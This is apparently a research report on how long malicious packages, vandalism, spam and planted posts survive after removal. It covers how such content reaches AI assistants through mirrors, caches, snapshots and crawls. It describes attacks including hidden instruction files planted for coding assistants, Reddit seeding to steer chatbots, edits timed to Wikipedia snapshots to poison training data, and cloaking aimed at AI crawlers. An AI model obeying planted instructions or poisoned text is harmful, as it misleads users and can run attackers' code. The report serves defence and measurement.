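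Projects outside a registry may also keep listing a package as a dependency after the registry removes it. North Korean attackers have posed as recruiters and used GitHub, a code-sharing site, to send programmers test assignments that depend on malicious packages. A registry may remove such a package quickly without anyone identifying the GitHub projects that refer to it. Installation will then fail in most cases, but it may still succeed if the project has a lock file like uv's.

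Mirrors, which are copies of a registry run by other organisations, have to process each removal separately. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* reports more than 4,500 malicious packages, in 7,200 versions, on the major mirrors of PyPI. In 2025, Ruohonen and Saddiqa counted about twice as many malware records for PyPI itself, although the two sets may not overlap much. The mirror count doesn't show how long each package stayed available after PyPI removed it.

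Bae and Yagemann's study of Go comes closer to measuring that. Developers usually host Go modules on GitHub, and Google runs a proxy that keeps copies so people can still build programs if the original disappears. In the 2025 campaign, attackers copied legitimate modules into their own accounts and added code that downloaded malware as soon as another program imported the module.

The researchers checked GitHub in June and requested the modules from Google's proxy in July. Of the 390 modules in both datasets, 74 had disappeared from GitHub by June, and the proxy still supplied all 74 in July. In a larger comparison, 1,586 of 2,289 malicious versions had lost their GitHub page by August, and the proxy had supplied 1,577 of those, or 99.4 percent, in July. Many of those pages may still have existed in July, so the larger comparison shows that the proxy had copied nearly all of these modules,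 but only the 74 show that copies outlasted the originals.

Even a short time on GitHub can thus lead to a lasting copy, but it doesn't always. Of the 2,113 malicious repositories (project folders) that the researchers found by searching GitHub, 1,723 matched no module in their proxy data. After the researchers reported the campaign, the Go team dealt with 1,377 of the malicious versions on the proxy, so the copies could be removed once someone had listed them.

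Insecure code on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, is even harder to withdraw. An answer may contain a security flaw even though its author meant to help, and being wrong does not break the site's rules. Readers can vote the answer down, comment on it or edit it, but people who have already copied the code will not hear about the correction. A copied snippet also has no package name or version number, so no one can issue an advisory telling its users to upgrade.

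### How malicious code reaches coding assistants

An assistant may repeat or ignore a false sentence it retrieves, but installing a malicious package usually runs the attacker's code. In *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, 94.4 percent of the malicious packages ran their attack code during installation and another 4.2 percent when a program imported them. A coding assistant that installs a package to test it may therefore do damage before reading the code.

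A malicious package can mislead coding assistants through its documentation, because they often read a package's README, the introduction its developers write, to learn how to use it. During the March campaign, a self-spreading program took over packages on npm and republished them with malware. Datadog found that the program fetched each package's original README so that the page would look the same. An assistant that judged one of those releases by its documentation would have read a genuine description of the earlier, harmless version.

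An assistant searching repositories for working examples can find an abandoned project that still lists a malicious package among its requirements. Search caches may hold such projects after GitHub deletes them. An assistant can also copy an insecure Stack Overflow answer into new code, where nothing shows that someone later warned about the answer.

Assistants can also suggest packages from memory. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) examines package names that current language models suggest, including names of packages that don't exist. At least 23 of the suggested names had belonged to malicious packages that the registries had already removed. Thirteen were on npm, which had replaced the malware with empty placeholders, and ten were on PyPI.

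Following one of those 23 suggestions would probably have been harmless. npm's placeholder contains no malware, and PyPI's administrators routinely block the name of a malicious package so that nobody can claim it again. The models may not have learned the names from the malicious packages, since attackers and models can independently come up with the same plausible name. The danger is greater when a suggested name is available, because an attacker can register it and wait for people to follow the suggestion. After the researchers ran their tests, someone uploaded malware under one of the names, and npm removed it.

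Malware from a hijacked release of LiteLLM has also run inside an AI coding tool. According to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026), the March attack came to light when the package crashed inside Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. The case does not show that an assistant had recommended the package.

In May 2026, attackers targeted AI coding assistants directly by uploading 36 malicious packages to three registries. On computers that installed them, the packages wrote the kind of instruction files that Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code read at the start of a session, with commands hidden in invisible characters. This account deserves some caution because it comes from Twinkle (2026), an AI agent that wrote a guest post for a security researcher's blog. If it is right, the instructions could keep influencing an assistant after the registries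 had removed all 36 packages, because removing a package from a registry doesn't delete files it has already written.

### Scanners and quarantine

Registries could shorten the detection lag by scanning every upload. *One Detector Fits All*, by Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, reports that PyPI began a trial of this in 2020 and ended it two years later because of the overwhelming number of false alarms. Legitimate packages also contact websites and start other programs, so a scanner can't treat either behavior as proof of malice.

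Newer detectors raise far fewer false alarms. Montaruli and colleagues set theirs to flag about one harmless package in 1,000 and ran it on 91,949 packages from PyPI over 37 days. It examined an average of about 2,485 packages a day, finding 2.48 malicious ones and raising 2.18 false alarms. One administrator could check those in minutes. The researchers also tested a setting that allows ten false alarms per 100 harmless packages. This suited a company that used only 1,596 packages, but on PyPI it would produce almost 250 false alarms a day.

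*MalGuard* (2025) reports a similar trial, in which a scanner flagged 144 of 64,348 new packages. Reviewers confirmed 113 of the 144 as malicious, or about four in five, a much better rate than most of the Wikipedia tools achieve. PyPI removed 109 of the 113. Of the 31 false alarms, 25 were demonstrations that users had uploaded as tests.

Neither trial shows how many malicious packages the scanner missed, and attackers can make such packages harder to catch. Montaruli and colleagues disguised malicious packages by encoding suspicious text or rewriting commands in equivalent forms, and the disguised packages got past several existing detectors 87 percent of the time. Training their own detector on disguised examples made it 2.5 times as robust but slightly worse at detecting undisguised malware.

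Quarantine shortens the time a malicious package stays available after it is detected. PyPI can hide a package from installers and lift the quarantine later if the report proves wrong. Because a mistake is easy to undo, administrators can quarantine a package before they finish investigating. PyPI also lets certain trusted reporters trigger a quarantine without waiting for an administrator.

Automatic quarantine stopped the Telnyx attack 1 hour 57 minutes after the first report. Quarantine took 1 hour 12 minutes for LiteLLM, about which PyPI had received 13 user reports. One possible explanation is that the automatic system waits for enough trusted people to agree, and fewer were looking at Telnyx. Two cases are too few to show whether the automatic system is usually faster.

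### Waiting before adopting a release

Users can also protect themselves by refusing releases that are only a few days old. PyPI recommends this and gives three days as an example. The installer applies the setting, so it should also work when a coding assistant runs the install command. In the terms used for the false sentence about the Harl Bridge, waiting lengthens *c*, the time before anyone copies the release, without shortening a malicious release's survival time *s*. Most malicious releases have gone by the time users would install them.

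Santos-Grueiro calculated that a strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases in the 12 hijackings, and a seven-day wait 40. Removal records don't show when the remaining release disappeared. JFrog advises waiting 14 days, which would also have covered the eight-day node-ipc case. JFrog sells a product that enforces such a wait, but its advice is consistent with its five examples.

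By default, recent versions of pnpm, an installer for JavaScript packages, wait until a release is a day old before installing it, but they accept a newer release if no older one meets the request. Users who want a strict wait have to set the period themselves.

Waiting to install updates also delays fixes for security flaws, which attackers may already be exploiting. Some update tools, including Dependabot and Renovate, skip the wait for security updates by default. PyPI advises people who delay updates to also check their packages for known flaws.

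Waiting to install new releases should work well as long as somebody scans them immediately, but it may work less well for malware whose effects appear only on certain victims' computers. In October, security firms found the malware within six minutes by examining new releases, which they can do however long users wait. The March attack on LiteLLM, however, was exposed by a crash that happened to somebody who had installed the new version within about an hour. This gives some support to the common objection that a malicious release will go undiscovered for longer if everyone waits.

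pnpm offers a second check for releases that outlast the wait. An optional setting refuses a release if it has weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier one, such as a missing record of the automated process that built it. It would have flagged 17 of Santos-Grueiro's 41 malicious releases, including all five that a one-day wait would have let through. It also blocked 16 of the 1,000 most downloaded npm packages, 14 of them because of one legitimate security fix that a developer had published by hand.

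Attackers can often supply the evidence too. Santos-Grueiro judged that attackers could have got 15 of the 17 flagged releases past the check with the access they already had. In the October attack, the project's own release system built, signed and published the malicious version, as LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged, so such a check would probably have accepted it.

Waiting protects users much less from new malicious packages. Refusing every release less than 14 days old would have blocked the Amazon credential stealer for its first two weeks on PyPI, but the package stayed available for another three and a half years.

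## Spam on forums, wikis and in search results

People were planting content for money long before chatbots existed. Spammers post promotional material in bulk on sites whose owners don't want it, and researchers have estimated how many people see each link and how much it earns. These studies are useful here because several follow whole campaigns as well as single posts, and a campaign can outlast every page in it if spammers add new pages as fast as others remove the old ones.

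### Links on Wikipedia

Wikipedia offers spammers less than most popular sites do. A link from a well-known site normally raises the linked page in search results, but Wikipedia marks its outgoing links "nofollow", which tells search engines not to count them. Spammers therefore gain only from readers who click, as West, Agrawal and colleagues explain in *Autonomous Link Spam Detection in Purely Collaborative Environments*. They collected 238,371 links that people added to the English Wikipedia in February and March 2011. Of the 188,210 that led to ordinary web pages, trusted editors removed 2,865, or 1.5 percent, with rollback, a quick form of revert reserved for blatantly unproductive edits. This figure is only a rough guide to how common spam was, because it leaves out spam that editors removed in other ways or never found, and includes edits that had other faults.

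*Link Spamming Wikipedia for Profit* (2011), by the same research group, explains why most of these spammers gained little. They hoped their links would stay up long enough to gather views, but Wikipedia's diligent editors removed them too soon. The researchers proposed that a spammer could instead try to get as many views as possible before a link was removed, by using trusted accounts to put large, eye-catching links on very popular pages.

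*Spamming for Science*, by West, Hayati and colleagues, describes two tests of link spam, one on the live Wikipedia site and one on blogs and forums. The Signpost interviewed the researcher responsible for the Wikipedia test in August 2010. In both tests, the links led to an imitation online pharmacy that could not take payment. On Wikipedia, three accounts posted 341 links, which lasted an average of 93 seconds. About 14,000 people saw them, or roughly 41 per link. In the other test, researchers ran a commercial spamming program against 66,226 blogs and forums for a month. Only 11.7 percent of the links reached public view, because spam filters and moderators stopped most of the rest.

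| | Wikipedia | Blogs and forums |
|---|---|---|
| Links that reached public view | 341 | 7,772 |
| Visits to the pharmacy | 6,307 | 2,059 |
| Visits per link | 18.5 | 0.26 |
| Attempted purchases | 8 | 3 |

The true figure for blogs and forums is below 0.13 visits per link, because more than half of the visits came from another trick, which left the pharmacy's address in websites' visitor logs. On Wikipedia, nearly half of the people who saw a link clicked on it. That rate is a poor guide to ordinary advertising, because some links promised a prize and did far better than plain ones. The eight attempted purchases were worth $1,940, considerably more than the links cost to post. West and colleagues concluded that the method could be profitable, at least until Wikipedia adapted.

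The experiment drew ethical objections like those to planted errors. The university's review board approved it only afterwards, partly because of a misunderstanding, and some academic reviewers were outraged.

Links that last 93 seconds can reach many readers but are very unlikely to enter a snapshot. The 341 links were up for a total of about 8.8 hours. If the researchers had posted them over one month and someone had taken a snapshot at a random moment in that month, it would have had about a 1 in 80 chance of containing any of them. An assistant that opened the live page would have seen a link only if it did so during the minute and a half that the link was up.

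The older strategy of hoping a link will persist makes more sense for someone who wants to influence an assistant than for a spammer. Crawlers copy rarely read articles as well as popular ones, and a planted sentence doesn't need a link, so "nofollow" doesn't affect it. The finding that patient spammers earned little from Wikipedia is therefore weak evidence that patient poisoning would fail.

Tools for catching link spam may also help less against plain text. West, Agrawal and colleagues built a classifier that caught 64 percent of spam links while wrongly flagging 0.5 percent of good ones. If 1.5 percent of 100,000 new links were spam, it would catch 960 of the 1,500 and flag about 490 good links, so about two-thirds of the links it flagged would be spam. Some of its more than 40 features describe the linked page, such as whether Google lists it as dangerous. A false sentence without a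 link has no linked page for the classifier to check.

### Hacked websites in search results

Spammers who want to reach people through search engines often break into other people's websites. In a search-redirection attack, they compromise a site that already ranks well and change it so that it sends people who searched for, say, a prescription drug to an unlicensed pharmacy. Visitors who come by another route may see the normal site, so the owner can easily miss the change. A related method, cloaking, shows a search engine's crawler different content from what people see.

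Leontiadis, Moore and Christin collected the results of 218 drug-related searches every day for nine months in 2010 and 2011 for *Measuring and Analyzing Search-Redirection Attacks in the Illicit Online Prescription Drug Trade*. More than 7,000 infected servers hosted about a third of the results. The researchers' follow-up, *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning* (2014), extended the work to more than 5 million search results over nearly four years and added 600 searches on other subjects that attract fraud, including antivirus software and online gambling.

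According to eWeek, the median time to clean an infected system eventually fell to about 15 days. The attackers made up for this by compromising more systems, and in late 2012 redirection attacks accounted for nearly 60 percent of the results for searches of this kind.

Fifteen days is thousands of times longer than the median revert time on Wikipedia. A small website has no patrollers, and its owner may rarely check it. A crawler that visits once a month would have an even chance of reaching a site during a 15-day infection. Someone who hacked a site to plant text for assistants could use cloaking to make the text harder to detect. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the names of their crawlers, so the site could in principle show the text only to those crawlers.

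Wang, Savage and Voelker (2013), in *Juice*, found even less pressure on attackers. They infiltrated GR, a botnet of compromised websites that one operator used to manipulate search rankings. GR was modest in size, and sites joined and left it slowly, whereas botnets that send email spam usually have to replace their machines often because defenders keep shutting them down. The researchers took GR's low turnover as a sign that few people were trying to clean its sites.

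A larger campaign could lose many sites with little effect on its traffic. *deSEO*, by John, Yu and colleagues, examined an attack that covered more than 5,000 web domains and drew more than 81,000 visits, or about 16 per domain. Cleaning one site would, on average, have reduced the attackers' traffic by about 0.02 percent. The researchers responded by searching for whole campaigns automatically, and their system found several others in records covering hundreds of billions of web addresses.

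All of these measurements are more than ten years old, and search engines have changed a lot since. The 15-day median in particular is a poor estimate of how long a hacked page lasts now. The finding about how attackers respond to faster cleaning is more likely to still hold today, because it depends only on new sites being easy to compromise.

### Posts on Reddit written for chatbots

Marketers now write Reddit posts so that chatbots will repeat them. They call this generative engine optimization or AI-engine optimization, after search engine optimization. Reddit consists of forums called subreddits, whose volunteer moderators can remove posts. OpenAI and Alphabet, Google's parent company, pay for access to Reddit's content, and Reddit is among the sources that chatbots cite most often.

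In July 2026, Reddit announced that its automated systems had caught 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day in the first quarter of the year, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). Users' exposure to spam was 20 percent lower than a year earlier. Reddit said it caught more spam because its tools had improved, not because spam had increased meaningfully. Neither figure measures how long spam stays up. Exposure can fall because Reddit removes posts sooner or because it stops more accounts before they post.

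According to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026), the announcement said Reddit had cut its enforcement time for hateful or violent content from hours to under five seconds. This figure does not apply to spam. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* adds that the five seconds run from detection to enforcement, so the figure, like PyPI's response times, leaves out the detection lag.

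Community moderators, rather than automated systems, made more than 52 percent of Reddit's post and comment removals in the second half of 2025, so survival times probably vary a great deal between subreddits. Zhang and colleagues cite research which found that Reddit communities with well-developed rules and institutions moderated misinformation more, while others consistently upvoted low-credibility content. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how long poisoned posts survive real moderation, but they expected that attackers would have to repost repeatedly in strict communities and that planted text would last longer on niche forums and personal blogs.

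In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, announced a ban on new posts about hormone replacement therapy and peptides, a broad group of compounds that includes weight-loss drugs. They wrote that companies were using the subreddit to influence AI search engines, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. Members can still discuss both subjects in weekly threads, Jacobs reports in *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts*.

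One moderator described companies that work out which kinds of question language models favour and then post similar ones, such as whether vitamin D is worth the hype. People with strong opinions reply, and the company's accounts mention its brand among the replies. Many of these accounts are "warmed up", with a posting history like an ordinary user's, and some belong to real people whom the company pays. The moderator relied mostly on recognising patterns and worried about punishing innocent members.

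A planted mention can also appear after a post has passed inspection. In another example from r/biohackers, an account started a thread about high cholesterol with screenshots from an app. After the thread drew comments, the account edited the original post to add a link, saying that people kept asking which app it was. A moderator eventually deleted the thread and told 404 Media that the app's makers had probably created it and used bots for some of the comments (*It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*). Because the account added the link after starting the thread, a study that timed only threads would overestimate how long the link survived.

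Short mentions are even harder to police, and a single sentence may be enough to influence an assistant's answer. Zhang told 404 Media that a moderator can hardly forbid people to recommend a restaurant because the comment might poison a language model.

Zhang and colleagues, who later simulated an attack on questions about supplements, link the subreddit's new rules to publicity about a draft of their paper. But the moderators attributed the ban to the flood of company posts, and they announced it more than two weeks before 404 Media's article on the research. They were therefore more likely reacting to real campaigns than to a laboratory result.

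The ban should make planting harder. A separate thread can have a title that closely matches what people ask a chatbot, while a comment in a weekly thread has only its own wording. The ban also gives moderators fewer places to check. But it covers new posts, so it does not by itself remove any older threads that contain planted mentions. It also restricts every member with an honest question about peptides.

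### How a campaign outlasts its posts

Moderators often have little time to remove a post before it can affect an AI assistant's answer. 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google*, from 2024, reports that Reddit users had seen new posts rank highly on Google within minutes. Shanzila Ahmed, whose company ReachLLM helps brands get cited by chatbots, told Bloomberg, in the article carried by The Star, that ChatGPT had cited some of ReachLLM's posts within a day of their being posted. Reddit later removed some of the same posts. Ahmed's approach was to keep publishing new content at regular intervals, so that chatbots would always have something to cite when Reddit removed the rest.

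A simple formula shows why this works. If a campaign adds λ posts a day and each stays up for an average of W days, the average number up at any moment is:

n = λ × W

If the posts appear at random moments and moderators remove them independently, at least one is up for a fraction 1 − e^(−n) of the time. The figures below are invented.

| New posts per day | Average survival | Average number up | Time with at least one up |
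|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 days | 3 | 95% |
| 1 | 1.5 days | 1.5 | 78% |
| 2 | 1.5 days | 3 | 95% |
| 1 | 1 hour | 0.04 | 4% |

If each post survives half as long, the campaign is still present 78 percent of the time, down from 95 percent, and the marketer can make up the difference by posting twice as often. The attackers in Leontiadis and colleagues' study responded similarly when owners began to clean sites faster. But if posts were removed within an hour, the marketer would need 72 a day to keep three up. The marketer could easily write that many with a language model, but so many posts on one subject would be much more noticeable.

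A moderator who traces a planted mention to an account can remove everything else the account has posted, much as an editor did with Halavais's errors on Wikipedia. So spammers have good reason to spread a campaign over many warmed-up accounts, as they spread earlier ones over thousands of hacked sites.

Some marketers avoid other moderators by creating new subreddits on narrow topics, which they then moderate themselves. Ahmed said that this had helped some customers in niche industries get cited. Nobody in such a subreddit has both the power and the motive to remove the posts, so they can stay up until Reddit itself intervenes. Ahmed acknowledged that the risk of suspension had grown as Reddit stepped up its efforts against spam.

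Platforms can also reduce λ, the number of new posts, instead of removing each one sooner. Reddit says it now checks for suspicious signs when someone creates an account, before they can post. It also asks suspicious automated accounts to verify that a human is behind them. These checks make each replacement post harder to publish, but they do less to stop real people whom companies pay to post from their own accounts.

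## Copies that remain after the source is corrected

When a moderator deletes a post or an editor reverts an edit, search engines and AI companies may already hold copies of the page, which they replace on their own schedules. Changing how often they copy pages does not, on average, help keep planted content out of an index, provided that the timing of the copies is unrelated to the edit and each copy replaces the last. In practice, people can time their edits around the copying, some holders never replace their copies, and some add pages faster than they remove them.

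### Four ways of copying a page

Wikimedia publishes snapshots of Wikipedia on fixed dates each month, and other organisations mirror the files, so an index built from the newest snapshot can be a month or more behind Wikipedia. Search companies choose when their crawlers visit each page.

Since 2021, Wikimedia Enterprise has offered a feed that sends each change as it happens. It also supplies metadata called credibility signals, which a customer could in principle use to hold back a doubtful edit until someone has checked it. An assistant can also fetch a page when a user asks about it. That should return the current text, but several AI companies keep the fetched page and reuse it for later questions.

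How soon a copy goes out of date depends on the subject. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) tracked changes to web pages by fetching the top search results for about 8,000 questions, then fetching them again after roughly an hour, 12 hours, a day and a week. It used the share of pages whose main text had changed to estimate a half-life, the time in which half the pages would change. The half-life was 3 hours for fast-moving subjects, 15 hours for a middle group, 16 days for slow subjects and 22 days for supposedly timeless ones.

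The two longest half-lives are extrapolations, since the researchers watched for only a week. If the half-life of 22 days is accurate, 61 percent of the pages on timeless subjects would differ from a copy made 30 days earlier. That figure includes any change of wording, and very few of these changes can have been corrections of planted content.

### Why the crawl interval cancels out

Suppose that a bad edit stays up for a time *L*, that a crawler visits the page at intervals of *T*, and that the edit appears at a random point between two visits. If *L* is shorter than *T*, the chance that a visit falls while the edit is up is *L/T*. When that happens, the bad copy stays in the index until the next visit, which comes *T* later. Averaged over many such edits, the time that each spends in the index is:

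(L/T) × T = L

If *L* is longer than *T*, several visits can find the same edit. The average number is again *L/T*, and each of those visits fills the index with the bad text for one interval, so the product is still *L*. For an edit that lasts 40 minutes, the figures are:

| Time between crawls | Chance that a crawl copies the edit | Time in the index if it does | Average over all such edits |
|---|---|---|---|
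| 10 minutes | 100% | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 1 hour | 67% | 1 hour | 40 minutes |
| 1 day | 2.8% | 24 hours | 40 minutes |
| 30 days | 0.09% | 30 days | 40 minutes |

The crawls can be unevenly spaced, as long as their timing is unrelated to the edit. With a million pages going through this process, the bad share of the index at any moment will on average equal the bad share of the source. Halving the time bad content survives at the source therefore halves the average time it stays in every index that copies the source. A search company can't get the same benefit by changing how often it crawls.

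The crawl interval does affect whether false content stays in the index for many short periods or fewer long ones. With a daily crawl, 35 of 36 such edits never reach the index and the other one stays for a whole day. That single day may do more harm than 24 separate hours, because people have longer to repeat the claim on other pages, where each copy has its own survival time. Frequent crawling also brings in legitimate updates sooner, which is a good reason to do it regardless of planted content.

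If a news event draws both vandals and readers to a subject, the average will understate how many people get a bad answer.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

Someone who knows when the next copy is due can time an edit to be included. If a 40-minute edit is certain to be in a monthly snapshot, it stays in an index built from that snapshot for 30 days, more than a thousand times the 40-minute average for the same edit made at a random time.

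Carlini and colleagues measured Wikipedia's revert times to investigate whether a poisoned edit could remain in a snapshot after editors had reverted it. At the time, Wikimedia made a snapshot of the English Wikipedia on the 1st and the 20th of each month. Each snapshot took nearly a day, so the software copied different articles at very different hours. But it went through the articles in the same order each time and at much the same pace, and Wikimedia published its progress. The researchers could therefore use the time it copied an article in one snapshot to predict when it would copy that article in the next. Their predictions were usually accurate to within about half an hour, with roughly another half hour of uncertainty because the snapshots don't record exactly when the software copied each article.

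An attack can still succeed when the predicted time is off by an hour, because about a third of the reverts in the study took longer than that. Combining the prediction errors with the revert times, the researchers estimated that an attacker could have got a malicious edit into the snapshot for 6.5 percent of English articles. Their estimates for 35 other languages ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2 percent, and 22 were higher than the English figure. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, which makes the timing easier to predict.

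The 6.5 percent is best understood as the average chance that a single attempt on an article succeeds. Several assumptions make it too low. When the researchers knew only the interval in which the software had copied an article, they counted an edit as successful only if it was in place by the start of the interval and survived until the end. They also didn't account for repeated attempts.

Other assumptions make the 6.5 percent estimate too high. The calculation leaves out account blocks and limits on editing speed, and it uses the best timing adjustment, chosen with hindsight. Carlini and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would poison that much of Wikipedia. But limits on mass editing would not stop someone who wanted to poison a single article.

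The estimate also uses the revert times of ordinary bad edits. A plausible falsehood would probably last longer, as most of Magnus's invented claims about philosophers did. Timing hardly matters for such an edit, because one that goes unnoticed for three months will be in the next snapshot no matter when it was made. Precise timing mainly helps with edits that patrollers would remove within minutes.

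The researchers were concerned with training data, but the same snapshots supply retrieval indexes such as Xiong and Zhang's, so a bad edit could reach an assistant by either route. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) ask the same question about comment sections and other public discussion pages, which web crawls collect for training data. Their method, HalfLife, estimates whether a planted comment would survive both the crawl and developers' later filtering. They conclude that poisoning training data through these pages is feasible too.

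### Random order and a holding period

The first of two remedies proposed by Carlini and colleagues is for Wikimedia to copy articles into its snapshot in random order, so that nobody could predict when a given article would be copied. If the copying took 24 hours and editors needed an average of 2.5 hours to find vandalism, the snapshot would miss roughly 90 percent of bad edits. The true average is probably longer, though, and an edit that lasts the whole day gets into the snapshot whatever the order.

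The second remedy is a holding period. Wikimedia would copy the articles, wait, apply any reverts trusted editors made during the wait, and then publish the snapshot. It would ignore other editors' changes, because a vandal could otherwise use the wait to delete good text. According to the researchers, extending the wait from five minutes to a day would cut the number of bad edits in the snapshot to a fifth.

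A holding period also changes the earlier result. If Wikimedia waits for a time *H*, an edit that lasts less than *H* never appears in the published copy, and one that lasts longer spends an average of *L − H* in the index instead of *L*. A one-day wait would keep out nine of the ten invented edits at the start of this report. The total time in the index would fall by a smaller proportion, from 5,000 minutes to 2,880, because the three-day edit could still get in during its first two days.

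Waiting longer brings diminishing returns. A month's wait would let in half as many hoaxes as a day's wait, judging by how slowly editors found the longer-lived hoax articles that Kumar and colleagues studied, but the text would be a month old before anyone could use it.

Wikimedia doesn't appear to have adopted either remedy. Carlini and colleagues told its researchers about the problem before publishing, and the researchers acknowledged it. Wikimedia has since replaced part of the system, but for other reasons. The stated aims in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* are to guarantee a level of service and switch off part of the old process. The plan doesn't mention random order or a holding period, and neither does Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), which records the decision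 to publish the new files.

The change may still have made precise timing harder. The new software takes current text from a central table, described in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025), instead of collecting it article by article over a day. Carlini and colleagues' predictions, based on each article's place in the queue, probably don't apply to files made this way. However, the snapshot dates are still public, and in early 2026 Wikimedia Phabricator showed no plan to stop using the old process to produce the article-text file that many existing tools rely on.

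Wikimedia also stopped the mid-month snapshots in January 2026. Attackers now have half as many chances to time an edit to a snapshot, but an edit that is captured lasts twice as long before the next snapshot replaces it. For edits made at random moments, the average time in an index stays the same.

The new XML export files come with checksums, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). A checksum lets people confirm that a file hasn't changed since Wikimedia made it, but it doesn't detect false sentences that were already in an article when the file was made.

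### Copies that nobody replaces

A bad edit copied into an index that is never updated, such as the one Xiong and Zhang froze, stays there for as long as anyone uses the index. Archives keep every old copy when they add a new one, so frequent visits, usually an advantage, make them more likely to store a bad edit permanently. An archive that copies a page every hour has a 67 percent chance of storing an edit that lasts 40 minutes, while one that copies it every month has a chance of less than 0.1 percent.

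A frozen copy protects against later changes to the source. Carlini and colleagues studied image collections that lack this protection because their makers distribute only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures separately. When a website's registration lapses, somebody else can buy the name and put different images at the old addresses. For $60 a year, the researchers could have controlled at least 0.01 percent of the images in either of two collections, one of 400 million images and the other of 700 million.

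Checksums protect against altered images by letting a user discard any image that no longer matches the original, but this also removes many images with harmless changes. Of the 2.9 million images in one 2018 collection that were still online five years later, only 1.1 million matched exactly. Websites had resized or re-encoded most of the others. A similar check on web pages would reject every page that someone had since corrected.

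### Removals that arrive late

The basic result also assumes that the holder processes a removal as fast as an addition. Suppose instead that new text enters the index at the first crawl, but text that has disappeared from the source stays for an extra time *D* after the crawler finds it gone. If *L* is shorter than *T*, the average time in the index becomes:

(L/T) × (T + D) = L + D × L/T

The interval no longer cancels out, and frequent crawling now makes matters worse. With a 40-minute edit and a three-day delay in removals:

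| Time between crawls | Chance that a crawl copies the edit | Time in the index if it does | Average over all such edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 67% | 3 days 1 hour | 48 hours 40 minutes |
| 1 day | 2.8% | 4 days | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 30 days | 0.09% | 33 days | 44 minutes |

A feed that delivers every edit immediately would copy all of these edits and keep each for the full three days and 40 minutes. A company that adds content faster therefore needs to remove it faster too.

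Such gaps can arise because software often has to handle deletions separately from edits. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *MediaWiki content history dataset issues*, from February 2026, a staff member asks, but does not establish, whether Wikimedia's internal copy might be missing some or all page deletions since a change in how the wikis report events. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, Wikimedia compares this copy with its source every day. That should limit how long such an error lasts, although the same list of issues includes doubts about the comparison's accuracy.

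Members of the public can also ask search engines to remove outdated content. Google's Refresh Outdated Content tool lets people report a search result that no longer matches the live page, even if they don't own the page. A request can take a few days to process. If Google approves it and the page still exists, Google removes the snippet and writes a new one when its crawler next visits. The page can still appear in results until then.

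The tool suits reverted vandalism better than most planted content. Google refuses a request if the false text is still on the page or if the page hasn't changed significantly, and removing one sentence may not be enough. The form asks for a word or two that used to be in the snippet, so whoever files it must have seen the stale text in the results. Each address needs its own request, and a single forum thread may have four or more addresses. A patroller who reverts hundreds of edits in an evening is unlikely to file a request for each one.

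### Deleted code in a search cache

Microsoft's Bing provides the clearest case of a copy outliving its source. In August 2024, researchers at the security company Lasso found that one of their GitHub repositories, briefly public by mistake, was still in Bing's index after they had made it private. When they asked about it, ChatGPT sometimes confirmed that the repository existed but gave none of its contents, while Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, returned data from when it was public.

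Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) listed repositories that organisations had made public at some point in 2024, picked out those that GitHub no longer showed, and looked for each in Bing's cache. The researchers recovered material from 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organisations, including more than 300 passwords, keys and similar secrets. Lasso named Amazon among the affected organisations, but Amazon denied being affected. TechCrunch reported that Lasso removed the references to Amazon on legal advice but stood by its research.

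Lasso notified Microsoft in November 2024. Microsoft rated the problem low severity and called the caching acceptable. By January 2025 it had closed public access to the cached pages, but Copilot could still read them. On 14 January, after the change, the researchers asked Copilot about a repository that was no longer on GitHub, and Copilot supplied code from it. The repository contained a tool that, according to Microsoft, people had built to get around the safeguards on its AI services.

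Most of these repositories held nothing malicious, and their owners had usually hidden them for ordinary reasons. But an assistant could retrieve a withdrawn malicious package, or a project that depends on one, in the same way. Lasso's count doesn't show how long the copies lasted, since the owners could have withdrawn the repositories a few days or many months before the researchers looked. It also doesn't show what share of withdrawn repositories Bing still had. The January test does show that an assistant can sometimes still read a cache after it has been closed to the public.

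### Measured ages of copies

Researchers have long found it hard to tell from outside how old a search engine's copy of a page is. In 2007, *Characterization of Search Engine Caches* compared the dates of cached pages with the dates the live pages had last changed. Google's copies were outdated most often and MSN's least often, but Yahoo's were further behind than Google's on average. Only 46 percent of live pages gave a usable date. Comparing the text didn't help, because a copy 100 days out of date was about as similar to the live page as a copy one day out of date. A false sentence changes so little of an article that such a comparison would probably miss it.

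The flyingpenguin blog post *Wikipedia Vandalism on “Black Tom” Entry* (2022) describes one case of reverted vandalism. At 00:13 on 20 February 2022, someone added hateful text to the Wikipedia article on a 1916 explosion. The text was removed six minutes later. On 4 March, 12 days later, the search engines DuckDuckGo and Qwant were still showing the vandalism, while Bing and Google seemed unaffected.

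If a search engine replaces its copy of a page every 12 days, at moments unrelated to the edits, it has about a 1 in 2,900 chance of copying a given edit that lasts six minutes. Wikipedia is vandalized so often that a few such copies are still bound to be made, and people write about the ones they notice. This would happen more often if an engine copied pages soon after each edit and then missed the revert. The post doesn't show which of these happened, or whether the two engines had separate copies.

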